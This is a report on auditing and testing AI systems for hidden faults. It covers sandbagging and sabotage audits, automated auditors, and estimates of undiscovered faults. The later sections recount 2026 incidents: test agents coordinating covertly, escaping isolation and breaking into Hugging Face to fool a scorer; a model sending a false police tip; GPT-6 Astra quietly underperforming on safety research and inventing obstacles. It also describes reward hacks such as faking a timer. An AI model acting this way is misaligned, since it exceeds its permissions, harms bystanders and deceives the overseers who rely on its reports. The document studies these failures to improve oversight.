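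The blue team, also of three or four people, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, it had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each guilty model was sandbagging and no more than 50 per cent confident that any innocent one was, and give the referee evidence he could follow. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use *probes* to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. In the second phase it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It did not learn the result of the first phase before starting the second.

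It classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. In the second phase it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, but would get one or none right about 19 per cent of the time. One game with five models therefore shows that the methods weren't reliable, but not that they were worse than guessing.

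The red team's best method was to train sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. Probes pointed to one sandbagger, but the double negatives caused false alarms.

Training worked better than inspection against sandbagging. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagger recovered its full ability on that test. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it didn't reliably identify the sandbaggers. A tester who only needs to know how capable a model is may not need to tell the two apart. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model develops on its own.

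The blue team knew it was looking for sandbagging, so it had a much smaller space to search than an auditor who must look for any kind of fault.

### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent play the Marks game repeatedly. It found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of runs and tended to get stuck on its first idea. The most useful tools were a search through the model's training data and interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something auditors can read. When another program pooled the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

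Pooling helped less than it might have. If the runs were independent and the pooling program always recognised a right answer, four runs would be enough to reach a success rate of 1 − 0.87⁴, or 43 per cent. Probably the runs followed some of the same wrong leads, or the program overlooked some right answers. Anthropic had also developed the agent on this same game, which may have inflated both figures.

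One hidden goal is a narrow basis for judging an auditor, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each into four models, using a different method for each. Their auditor, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

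The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent on the hardest group of models, whose training had penalised them for confessing.

Having the model write the user's messages worked well in one case. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, so the auditor rarely noticed the bias in ordinary chat. When the model wrote as a user, it kept inventing people who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model.

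In other cases the auditor had the evidence but misread it. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but auditors took it for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. In her study of Pearl Harbor, Wohlstetter drew the same distinction between having a signal and recognising it.

Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it. They also included two versions that weren't trained to sabotage. When a user asked one saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, it emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was fixed.

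An automated auditor generated, scored and summarized about 2,100 transcripts. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Sam Bowman, the human auditor, then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and identified all five models correctly within two hours.

The automated auditor had flagged the sabotage in nearly every individual transcript where it occurred, but the evidence disappeared when it combined the scores. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2. The overall average is 2.07, which looks the same as the average for a model that committed no sabotage. The evidence is lost at the scoring stage, and reading the extreme cases is an easy way to avoid this. Bowman found the score for "bizarre" behaviour especially useful, which auditors can apply without knowing in advance what the behaviour will be.

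Treutlein and colleagues think the automated auditor would have caught every saboteur by itself if it had compared them with one of Anthropic's released models, which makes the result less discouraging for automation. Even the innocent versions behaved worse than the released models. But saboteurs that tried to hide would have been harder for both the automated auditor and Bowman to catch. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that auditors also had difficulty in a game where one researcher sabotaged some runs of AI safety experiments and auditors judged each run without knowing whether it had been sabotaged.

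### Secrets that somebody thought of

All these rates are for faults that a researcher thought of and managed to train into a model. An auditor that finds 58 per cent of them may find far fewer of the faults that nobody thought of. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a fault added by narrow extra training may leave clearer traces in a model than one that develops gradually.

Some planted secrets are also easy to find because the model talks about them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an audit of 163 models with planted biases. The more readily a model put its bias into words, the more successful the auditor tended to be, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match). A bias the model can't describe would be harder to find, and a fault that no one planted could easily be like that.

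Other planted secrets barely show in a model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The paper's detection method worked on all seven. An auditor who missed the behaviour in one of the other six may have had little to find, so audit success rates can be too low as well as too high.

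The scoring of an auditing game can also leave out a real discovery. In the sabotage audit, Bowman noticed that one of the innocent models, while acting as a monitor, had written a clearly false and misleading report that nobody had planted. In the game, this was a distraction that might have led him to accuse the wrong model, but in a real audit it would have been a finding. Organisers could keep a second list for unplanted faults that auditors find.

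Auditors do find such faults. Bricken and colleagues also built an agent that holds hundreds of conversations at once and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. When Anthropic used it on Claude 4, it also found, without being asked to look for it, the "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift towards mystical themes.

### Estimating what both teams missed

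When a real system has no planted answer, two teams can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many faults remain. Biologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals.

Suppose team A finds 30 faults and team B, working separately, finds 24, and 12 faults are on both lists. Team A found 12 of B's 24, which is half. If A also found half of all the faults, the total is 60:

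total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different faults, so roughly 18 remain. After a standard correction for small numbers, the estimated total has a margin of error from about 42 to 75, so anywhere from 0 to about 33 faults might remain.

Now suppose the two teams have similar training and look in the same places, so that 20 faults are on both lists.

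| | Independent teams | Teams with shared habits |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 30 | 30 |
| Found by B | 24 | 24 |
| Found by both | 12 | 20 |
| Different faults found | 42 | 34 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 36 |
| Faults that seem to remain | 18 | 2 |
| Faults that do remain, if the true total is 60 | 18 | 26 |

The teams with shared habits have found fewer faults, yet their work looks almost finished, so a manager who used the estimate to decide when to stop testing would stop at the wrong time.

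*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, which applies the formula to two sets of records, gives four conditions for using it. For two teams testing an AI system, they would be:

- The teams are independent, so that a fault on A's list is no more likely than any other to be on B's.
- Someone can tell when two reports describe the same fault. If they miss some matches, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.
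- Every fault is equally easy to find.
- The system doesn't change between the two tests.

The third condition almost never holds, and when it fails, the estimate is too low, just as it is when teams share habits. Suppose a system has 30 obvious faults, each of which a team has an 80 per cent chance of finding, and 30 subtle ones with a 10 per cent chance. Two independent teams would each find about 27 faults and share about 19.5. The formula then gives a total of about 37 instead of 60. A fault that neither team could find doesn't affect the estimate at all.

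The teams also can't detect the problem from their two lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of health records, explains that checking whether sources depend on each other always requires at least one more source. Even a third list may not be enough. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a three-list version on AI agents' actions, with a separate ledger providing the true count. In one simulation, the logs lost an additional fifth of the actions that the third list couldn't see. The method's 95 per cent range then contained the true count only 19 per cent of the time. An analyst would have had no warning, because the range was barely wider than before.

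The estimate is most useful as a reason to keep looking. If two teams share few findings, there is probably a lot left to find, unless they were deliberately looking in different places. If they share many, they may have found nearly everything, or they may just think alike.

A newer method needs only one team. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. It builds on a 1953 formula that divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If there are 10 of these in 1,000 sessions, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 1 per cent. If every kind found so far has appeared many times, the next session probably won't show a new one.

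Developers who recalculate this figure after every session will eventually get a low value by luck and may stop too soon. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that remains valid however often developers check it. This limit was tighter than limits based on the older formula on records of real coding sessions.

Their method avoids the problem of two like-minded teams, but the test sessions have to resemble real use or differ from it in a way the developers know. Someone also has to recognise a failure, which is hard when the failure is strange. A limit of 0.1 per cent still allows 1,000 sessions in every million to contain an unfamiliar failure, and it does not measure how serious those failures would be.

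### How alike AI testers are

Since AI auditors are cheap, a developer might run several models and treat them as independent teams. The best evidence against doing so comes from a study of software bugs. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten AI models search for bugs in 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025. They compared the results with the 2,457 bugs the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

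The best run found 20.8 per cent of those bugs. Most of the other problems the models reported also seem to have been real, but of different kinds. The models reported a lot of wrong arithmetic and faulty comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed missing cases and bugs that show up only in a particular set-up or on the screen.

The models were much more like one another than like the maintainers in which bugs they found. Other models found a bug about 5 per cent of the time when all nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna missed it, and 87 per cent of the time when all nine found it. If the other models had picked bugs at random within each type, these figures would have been between 12 and 17 per cent. Some bugs are easier to find, which explains part of this pattern, but the overlap estimate would be too low whatever the cause.

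Running a model again still helps somewhat. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9 per cent of the maintainers' bugs in a single run, on average, and 26.7 per cent in five runs combined. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) likewise reports that eight readings by one AI auditor caught 30 per cent of faulty programs, with each extra reading adding less.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a system is clean. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes three auditor models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that checked 40 runs by AI agents for cheating and all found no cheating in any of them. In a separate check, they caught all five known cases of cheating, so they can evidently recognise the obvious kind. But they would also have agreed on all 40 runs if they shared the same blind spot.

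Adding a different kind of checker seems more promising than adding another model. Dong paired an AI auditor with fixed rules derived from a data set's documentation. The two flagged overlapping but different sets of faults, and together caught 112 of 140. With scientific reports, a program that traced each number to its source caught all 49 reports whose numbers didn't match, but none of the 25 in which someone had also falsified the source. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. For the harbour plan, this would mean adding a tug captain to the red team before adding a third naval officer.

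### Language models as wargame players

Schelling valued an opponent who thinks of moves that would never occur to the planner. An AI model can play this part only if some of its ideas differ from those of the people in the room.

The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, have tried using AI models as advisers to players. In April 2025, six people played a geopolitical crisis on In-Q-Tel's Snow Globe system, each with an AI assistant. The players chose their assistants' personalities from options such as Pacifist, Aggressor and Tactician. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that three-quarters of those surveyed said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered.

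The result is encouraging, but the evidence is very slight. Three-quarters of six isn't a whole number, so probably only four people answered and three said yes. An idea that is new to one player may be obvious to another, and the survey didn't establish whether the ideas were any good.

Giving assistants different personalities doesn't guarantee different ideas. In a trial before the game, In-Q-Tel tailored an assistant to each player and was surprised by how similarly the assistants behaved. The small model also kept recommending negotiation, even when that didn't suit its assigned personality. The larger model in the April game followed its assigned personalities better.

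In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play the whole Red side, Russia, in a wargame against 15 military representatives from NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, under naval escort. When Norway tried to board it, the model sent armed coastguard ships, banned exports of Arctic oil, complained to the United Nations and staged film footage that made Norway look like the aggressor.

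In a move that would have suited Van Riper, the model declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and cited a treaty on safety at sea. Latvia's attaché pointed out that the treaty doesn't provide for such a zone, but the NATO players still had to argue about how to answer a claim that sounded plausible. The model had probably made a factual error, but a real government might make the same false claim on purpose, so the mistake gave Blue something useful to prepare for.

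Experts on Russia thought the model was too sensible. It never made a nuclear threat or a wildly disproportionate move, and its plans never suffered from bad logistics or false reports from subordinates. Wolfe blames the instructions, which penalised escalation, and the tendency of such models to produce "consensus-style outputs". A Red player that favours the consensus move is badly suited to finding surprises. However, the model was already old by then, and a newer one with different instructions might play less predictably.

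Models have also gone to the other extreme. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play nuclear crises against one another, and that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. RAND's two versions of the Cold War Game differed just as sharply in the 1950s. The rules and instructions evidently shape the outcome a great deal with models too.

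Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models, not people. They suspect models escalate partly because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats much more than backing down. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, help umpires judge unusual moves and search the notes for patterns afterwards.

They are right that such games can't predict what a government will do. But the games can still help planners find moves they missed, because planners can judge a suggestion on its merits, whoever made it. If a model proposes hiring away the tug crews, the planners can call the tug firm and ask whether it would work.

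A direct test of whether models add anything would be fairly easy to run. Officers would list every way they could think of to stop the brigade from sailing, and several AI models would do the same. A harbour pilot would then mark the workable ideas on a combined list, without knowing who had proposed each one. The models' contribution would be the workable ideas that no officer had listed, with each idea counted once even if several models proposed it.

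## AI systems that acted outside the test plan in 2026

An AI model that proposes hiring away the tug crews does no harm by itself, because people still decide whether to use the idea. In 2026, three reports from AI developers described models that nobody had asked to play Red but that acted on their own in ways nobody had planned. OpenAI models attacked another company's computers, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a police force, and another OpenAI model did some of its assigned work badly without saying so.

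### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and must build a working attack. It proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

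In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet connection, and each was supposed to work alone. But they all installed software from the same store inside OpenAI's network, and the store could fetch files from outside. This linked the agents to one another and, indirectly, to the internet.

The test also included impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be attacked through the weakness the agent is told to use. They included these programs because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is usable.

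The impossible tasks were a major cause of what followed. Unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some agents had enough computing budget to work for days, and those that couldn't find an honest solution kept looking for other ways to pass.

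OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | In training, agents that couldn't reach files they needed left notes for one another in the store, which became a message board. By 26 May some had reached the internet. | An internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | In an ExploitGym run, agents took administrator control of the store. | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the test and found the message board, but advised that the run need not stop. |
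| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic made the store crash. | Responders discovered the takeover, rebuilt the store and closed the routes they had found. |
| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board. | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. |

The decision on 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also singles it out. The responders knew which test was responsible, and that its agents were communicating with one another and using the store to move through the network. Perhaps hacking looked normal to them because a hacking test was running. An officer in Hawaii made a similar mistake in 1941 when he assumed the planes on the radar were American.

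According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or its significance when they dealt with the crash the following week. They treated the problem as a security flaw in the store, fixed it and let testing continue.

Rebuilding the store erased the messages but didn't change the models' habits. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks the first board existed, and later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for going beyond their permitted limits. One agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of its computer, changed the time and received a reward.

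From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attackers gained control of some of its computers and copied private data. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI limited them to a period that excluded the warnings in May. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts, and found that it made mistakes.

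The agents were trying to get a passing score, but the two reports differ on how they expected the attack to help. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right flag for any task. The agents did not submit these flags because they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. Most of them apparently attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool that scorer.

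Hundreds of agents broke into another company largely to get past a scoring check that OpenAI had never built. An agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds. One noted that it was outside the intended scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. None alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered doing so.

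Hugging Face discovered the attack independently when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real alarms from noise, flagged the intrusion. By 13 July the company had locked the agents out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, concluded that AI agents had carried out the whole attack. Staff had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They had to use an open-weight model because the commercial models they tried first refused to handle the attackers' commands.

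Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the attack. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one that someone had tricked into helping or an open-weight one without restrictions, and it reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not mention the possibility that the attack had come from a developer's own test.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents that were taking over parts of its own systems. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. The break-in had begun nine days earlier, and 23 days had passed since the on-call staff advised against stopping the run.

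OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym and shut down the research model and closely related models. It also tightened network restrictions and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training runs and evaluations. The most serious alarms now page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, responders seem to have needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI also plans to specify in advance who may pause a test and who must approve a restart.

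Following this rule could take a lot of staff time. If an experiment has 30,000 runs and the monitor raises a false alarm in one run out of 1,000, staff would face 30 false alarms. At half an hour each, these would take 15 hours. Staff might then start dismissing alarms quickly, as Israeli officers did after their false alarm in April 2023.

OpenAI says its improved monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the improvements after the incident, when its staff knew what to look for.

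OpenAI also built a new test of whether a model exceeds its instructions when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement on a known failure, but even if OpenAI tried 100 cases, zero failures would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. That rate could still mean many failures in a run the size of ExploitGym, which launched tens of thousands of agents. Astra also comments on being tested much more often than Sol did, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test.

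### Claude on real websites

On 18 July, the day before OpenAI's alarm, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told it to do this. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form there, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder.

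Anthropic's staff seem to have assumed that example tasks on ordinary websites would be harmless. The pages were chosen at random, so probably nobody had looked at the Philadelphia page about unsolved murders beforehand. In a separate incident, a Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it was supposed to stop before submitting them. The Philadelphia case is less clear, because sending information is an obvious example of a task on such a page. The model's instructions never called for a false statement to the police, but they did tell it to carry out the tasks it made up.

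The police website filtered out the tip as spam before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but also meant that no detective would call Anthropic to ask about the tip. Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

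Anthropic had already dealt with other incidents in which its models took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. It judged those actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept trying to solve the exercise and sometimes tried to stop it. Researchers edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but attacked anyway.

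After those incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that monitors models in real time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier looks for models that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly obtain internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent evaluations for escapes.

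These measures deal with break-outs like the one at OpenAI, but they would probably have missed the Philadelphia tip. Haiku was allowed to use the internet, so it didn't need to break through anything. Its action was harmful because of what it wrote and who would receive it.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most of the cases it described, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

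The suspension should prevent another false tip during an evaluation, but it makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a copy of a website may not respond as the real one would. A less drastic rule would let a model read any page but submit forms only on sites that testers had approved. Testers could write that rule without predicting a false murder tip, because they would only need to know that a submitted form reaches somebody.

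### GPT-6 Astra and safety research

OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would break rules before releasing it in September 2026. In its safety overview, OpenAI concluded that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but also found that Astra could evade monitors of its reasoning when testers told it to. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quoted OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak as "deeply worried" that models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor.

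Those tests looked mainly for forbidden actions. OpenAI's staff later noticed that Astra sometimes didn't do permitted work properly. While helping with safety research, it abandoned solutions that worked and invented obstacles. OpenAI published the finding in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* on 4 November 2026, about two months after the release.

To confirm what the staff had seen, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when told the work was safety research, and about 16 per cent when told it was capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

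A single score would not have revealed this, because a result of 10 per cent on a hard task looks like a lack of ability, and Astra failed most of the items under either description. If the items were independent, OpenAI would need about 490 items under each description to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size. Employees could not have spotted it by comparing a few successes and failures, but they noticed it because Astra gave strange excuses.

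Describing the work as capabilities research had an effect similar to that of the password in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, though it was weaker and nobody had planned it.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The drop in the quality of the model's work was associated with ethical doubts, some of which OpenAI accepts were reasonable. Many of the tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for those. A researcher can respond to a refusal by rewording the request or using another model, but a researcher who unknowingly gets poor work may wrongly conclude that a safety method has failed.

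The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI did not find the exact cause. It can use the matched test to check later models for the same gap, but can't yet be sure of preventing it.

### Free play without a Red cell

Van Riper had a staff of about 90 and planned his strike for days. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a very rare behaviour was likely to appear in at least one of them. Only one agent had to start a message board, because the others could use it once they found it. If each of 20,000 agents had a one in 10,000 chance of starting one, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent.

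The agents surprised their testers as Schelling hoped an opponent would, although nearly all of them ran on the same model. They started with different tasks, saw different parts of the system and shared what they found. A test with thousands of long runs may therefore produce more surprises than a short test, even if the model is no more inventive.

However, the agents didn't have the free play that Van Riper was promised. Under their instructions, they could use only the intended weakness, and doing anything else would count as failure. But OpenAI's system didn't check how they got the flag, so it didn't enforce this limit. By contrast, the white cell in Millennium Challenge enforced so many limits that Red could no longer win.

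The controllers in 2002 could also see both sides and stop the simulation whenever they liked, and the ships they refloated had sunk only in the simulation. OpenAI's on-call staff could advise stopping the test but apparently had no rule for when to do so. In Philadelphia, nobody at Anthropic seems to have been watching for a harmful form when the model sent it. Graders of Astra's work could count completed items, but they couldn't tell from a low count that the model could have done better.

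Hugging Face was in Blue's position, but it had not agreed to take part. It defended itself well because it runs its own security monitoring. A smaller company might have taken much longer to notice, and nobody could have undone the damage by starting over, as the organizers of a wargame can.

### Whether these were failures of imagination

Developers already knew that models cheat on tests. OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in all current leading models, and it had published research on the problem a decade earlier. On this view, the surprises were failures to act. OpenAI's staff had seen the message board and the internet access weeks before the attack and could have stopped the runs, so the company didn't need more imaginative testers.

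For the Hugging Face attack, this is mostly right. OpenAI's later investigation found that on 26 May, about six weeks before the break-in, some agents had used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face's site. It isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI knew this at the time. But the message board alone showed that agents were cooperating when they were supposed to work separately, and the responders knew about it on 27 June. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

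After reading a description of AI agents attacking from many short-lived test environments, OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, thinking that OpenAI might be a victim. They knew that models cheat, but they too had apparently failed to imagine that their own models might attack an outside company to do it. American commanders in 1941 likewise knew that Japan might attack but expected the attack to come in the Far East.

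A failure of imagination can also keep people from acting. If the responders in June thought the worst outcome was a spoiled test result, letting the run continue was reasonable. It looks reckless only to someone who has considered that the agents might harm other people. In the terms used at the start of this report, OpenAI had thought of cheating but not allowed for it, and may not have thought of cheating by attacking a bystander.

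The argument fits the Philadelphia tip less well, because Haiku had no score to gain from tipping off the police and so wasn't cheating. Anthropic knew that its models sometimes took actions on real systems and responded by guarding against escapes. It needed a broader idea of what could go wrong when a model stays within its permissions.

It fits Astra least well. Researchers had long worried that models might hide their abilities, but earlier tests mostly concerned models acting to appear weak or safe, and OpenAI had seen nothing in GPT-5.6 Sol that gave it reason to expect a difference between safety work and other work. Its staff then took some odd behaviour seriously before they could explain it and designed a test to find out whether it was real, which OpenAI's responders had failed to do in June.

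## Scoring actions that no rubric listed

OpenAI's staff discovered GPT-6 Astra's poor safety work because they read what the model had done instead of relying on its scores. Nobody reads most runs that closely, so the scorer's rules determine whether an unexpected action gets credit. The scorer may fail a good solution that the test's author never thought of, and it passes any trick that happens to satisfy the check.

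### An airline booking

τ2-bench, a test by the company Sierra, puts models to work in simulated customer service. In one task the model works for an airline that forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and a customer asks for a change. The answer key expects a refusal. In 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy let every passenger change cabin, and let passengers in better cabins change flights. It proposed to upgrade the customer first and then move the flights by two days. The benchmark marked this as a failure.

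In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic called the answer "insightful (and legitimate)". But in the longer technical report on the model, it described the same steps as a loophole and noted that the model could move the customer back to a cheaper cabin afterwards. Opus 4.5 also got around the rule by cancelling a booking and making a new one. In its reasoning about a customer whose relative had died, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking".

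Both descriptions can be right, depending on why the airline has the rule. If the airline wants to charge for flexibility, a customer who buys an upgrade has given it what it wanted. But if the customer then returns to the cheap fare, the rule has no effect. An umpire could have asked the airline what the rule was meant to do. Under the answer key, only a refusal was correct, so a paid upgrade got the same mark as a plain mistake.

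Anthropic corrected the airline tasks, fixing the loopholes along with other faults in set-up and grading, and published scores for both versions:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 scored no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks but led by about ten points on the corrected ones, a result in which Anthropic had an interest. The older Opus 4.1 also gained almost 15 points, so the other repairs probably mattered considerably. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in an earlier version. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models. It also found that Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes once the policy explicitly ruled out every route to a changed flight.

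### A stopped clock

The opposite error appears in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. The scorer worked out the correct answer, compared it with the output of o3's routine and timed the run. The routine searched the scorer's working data for the correct answer and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish. The scorer therefore recorded a correct answer produced in almost no time. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

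METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on another set, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program there. Reviewers found some cases by opening runs with suspiciously high scores. This doesn't work when a test caps its scores at 1, because a run that cheats can then get the same score as a perfect solution. For those tasks, they had another model search the transcripts.

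METR compared the two methods on runs by an older Claude model. It found three cheats by looking at high scores and four by using the AI monitor, and two of these were the same. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five METR had found. The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, but METR also thought its count might be a significant underestimate.

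Catching blatant cheating may be largely solved. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, found that an AI judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases. Other cases are hard even to define. METR counted it as cheating when agents tried to read the answers to a programming contest, even though the test environment contained no answers.

By June 2026, how evaluators scored cheating could decide a model's whole result. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Counting the cheats as failures, METR's usual practice, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours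 but removed all the data for some of the most informative long tasks.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At METR's later estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule can shift the result by the equivalent of over 16 months of progress. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Publishing all three was still right, because a reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would not have known how much the result depended on the scoring rule.

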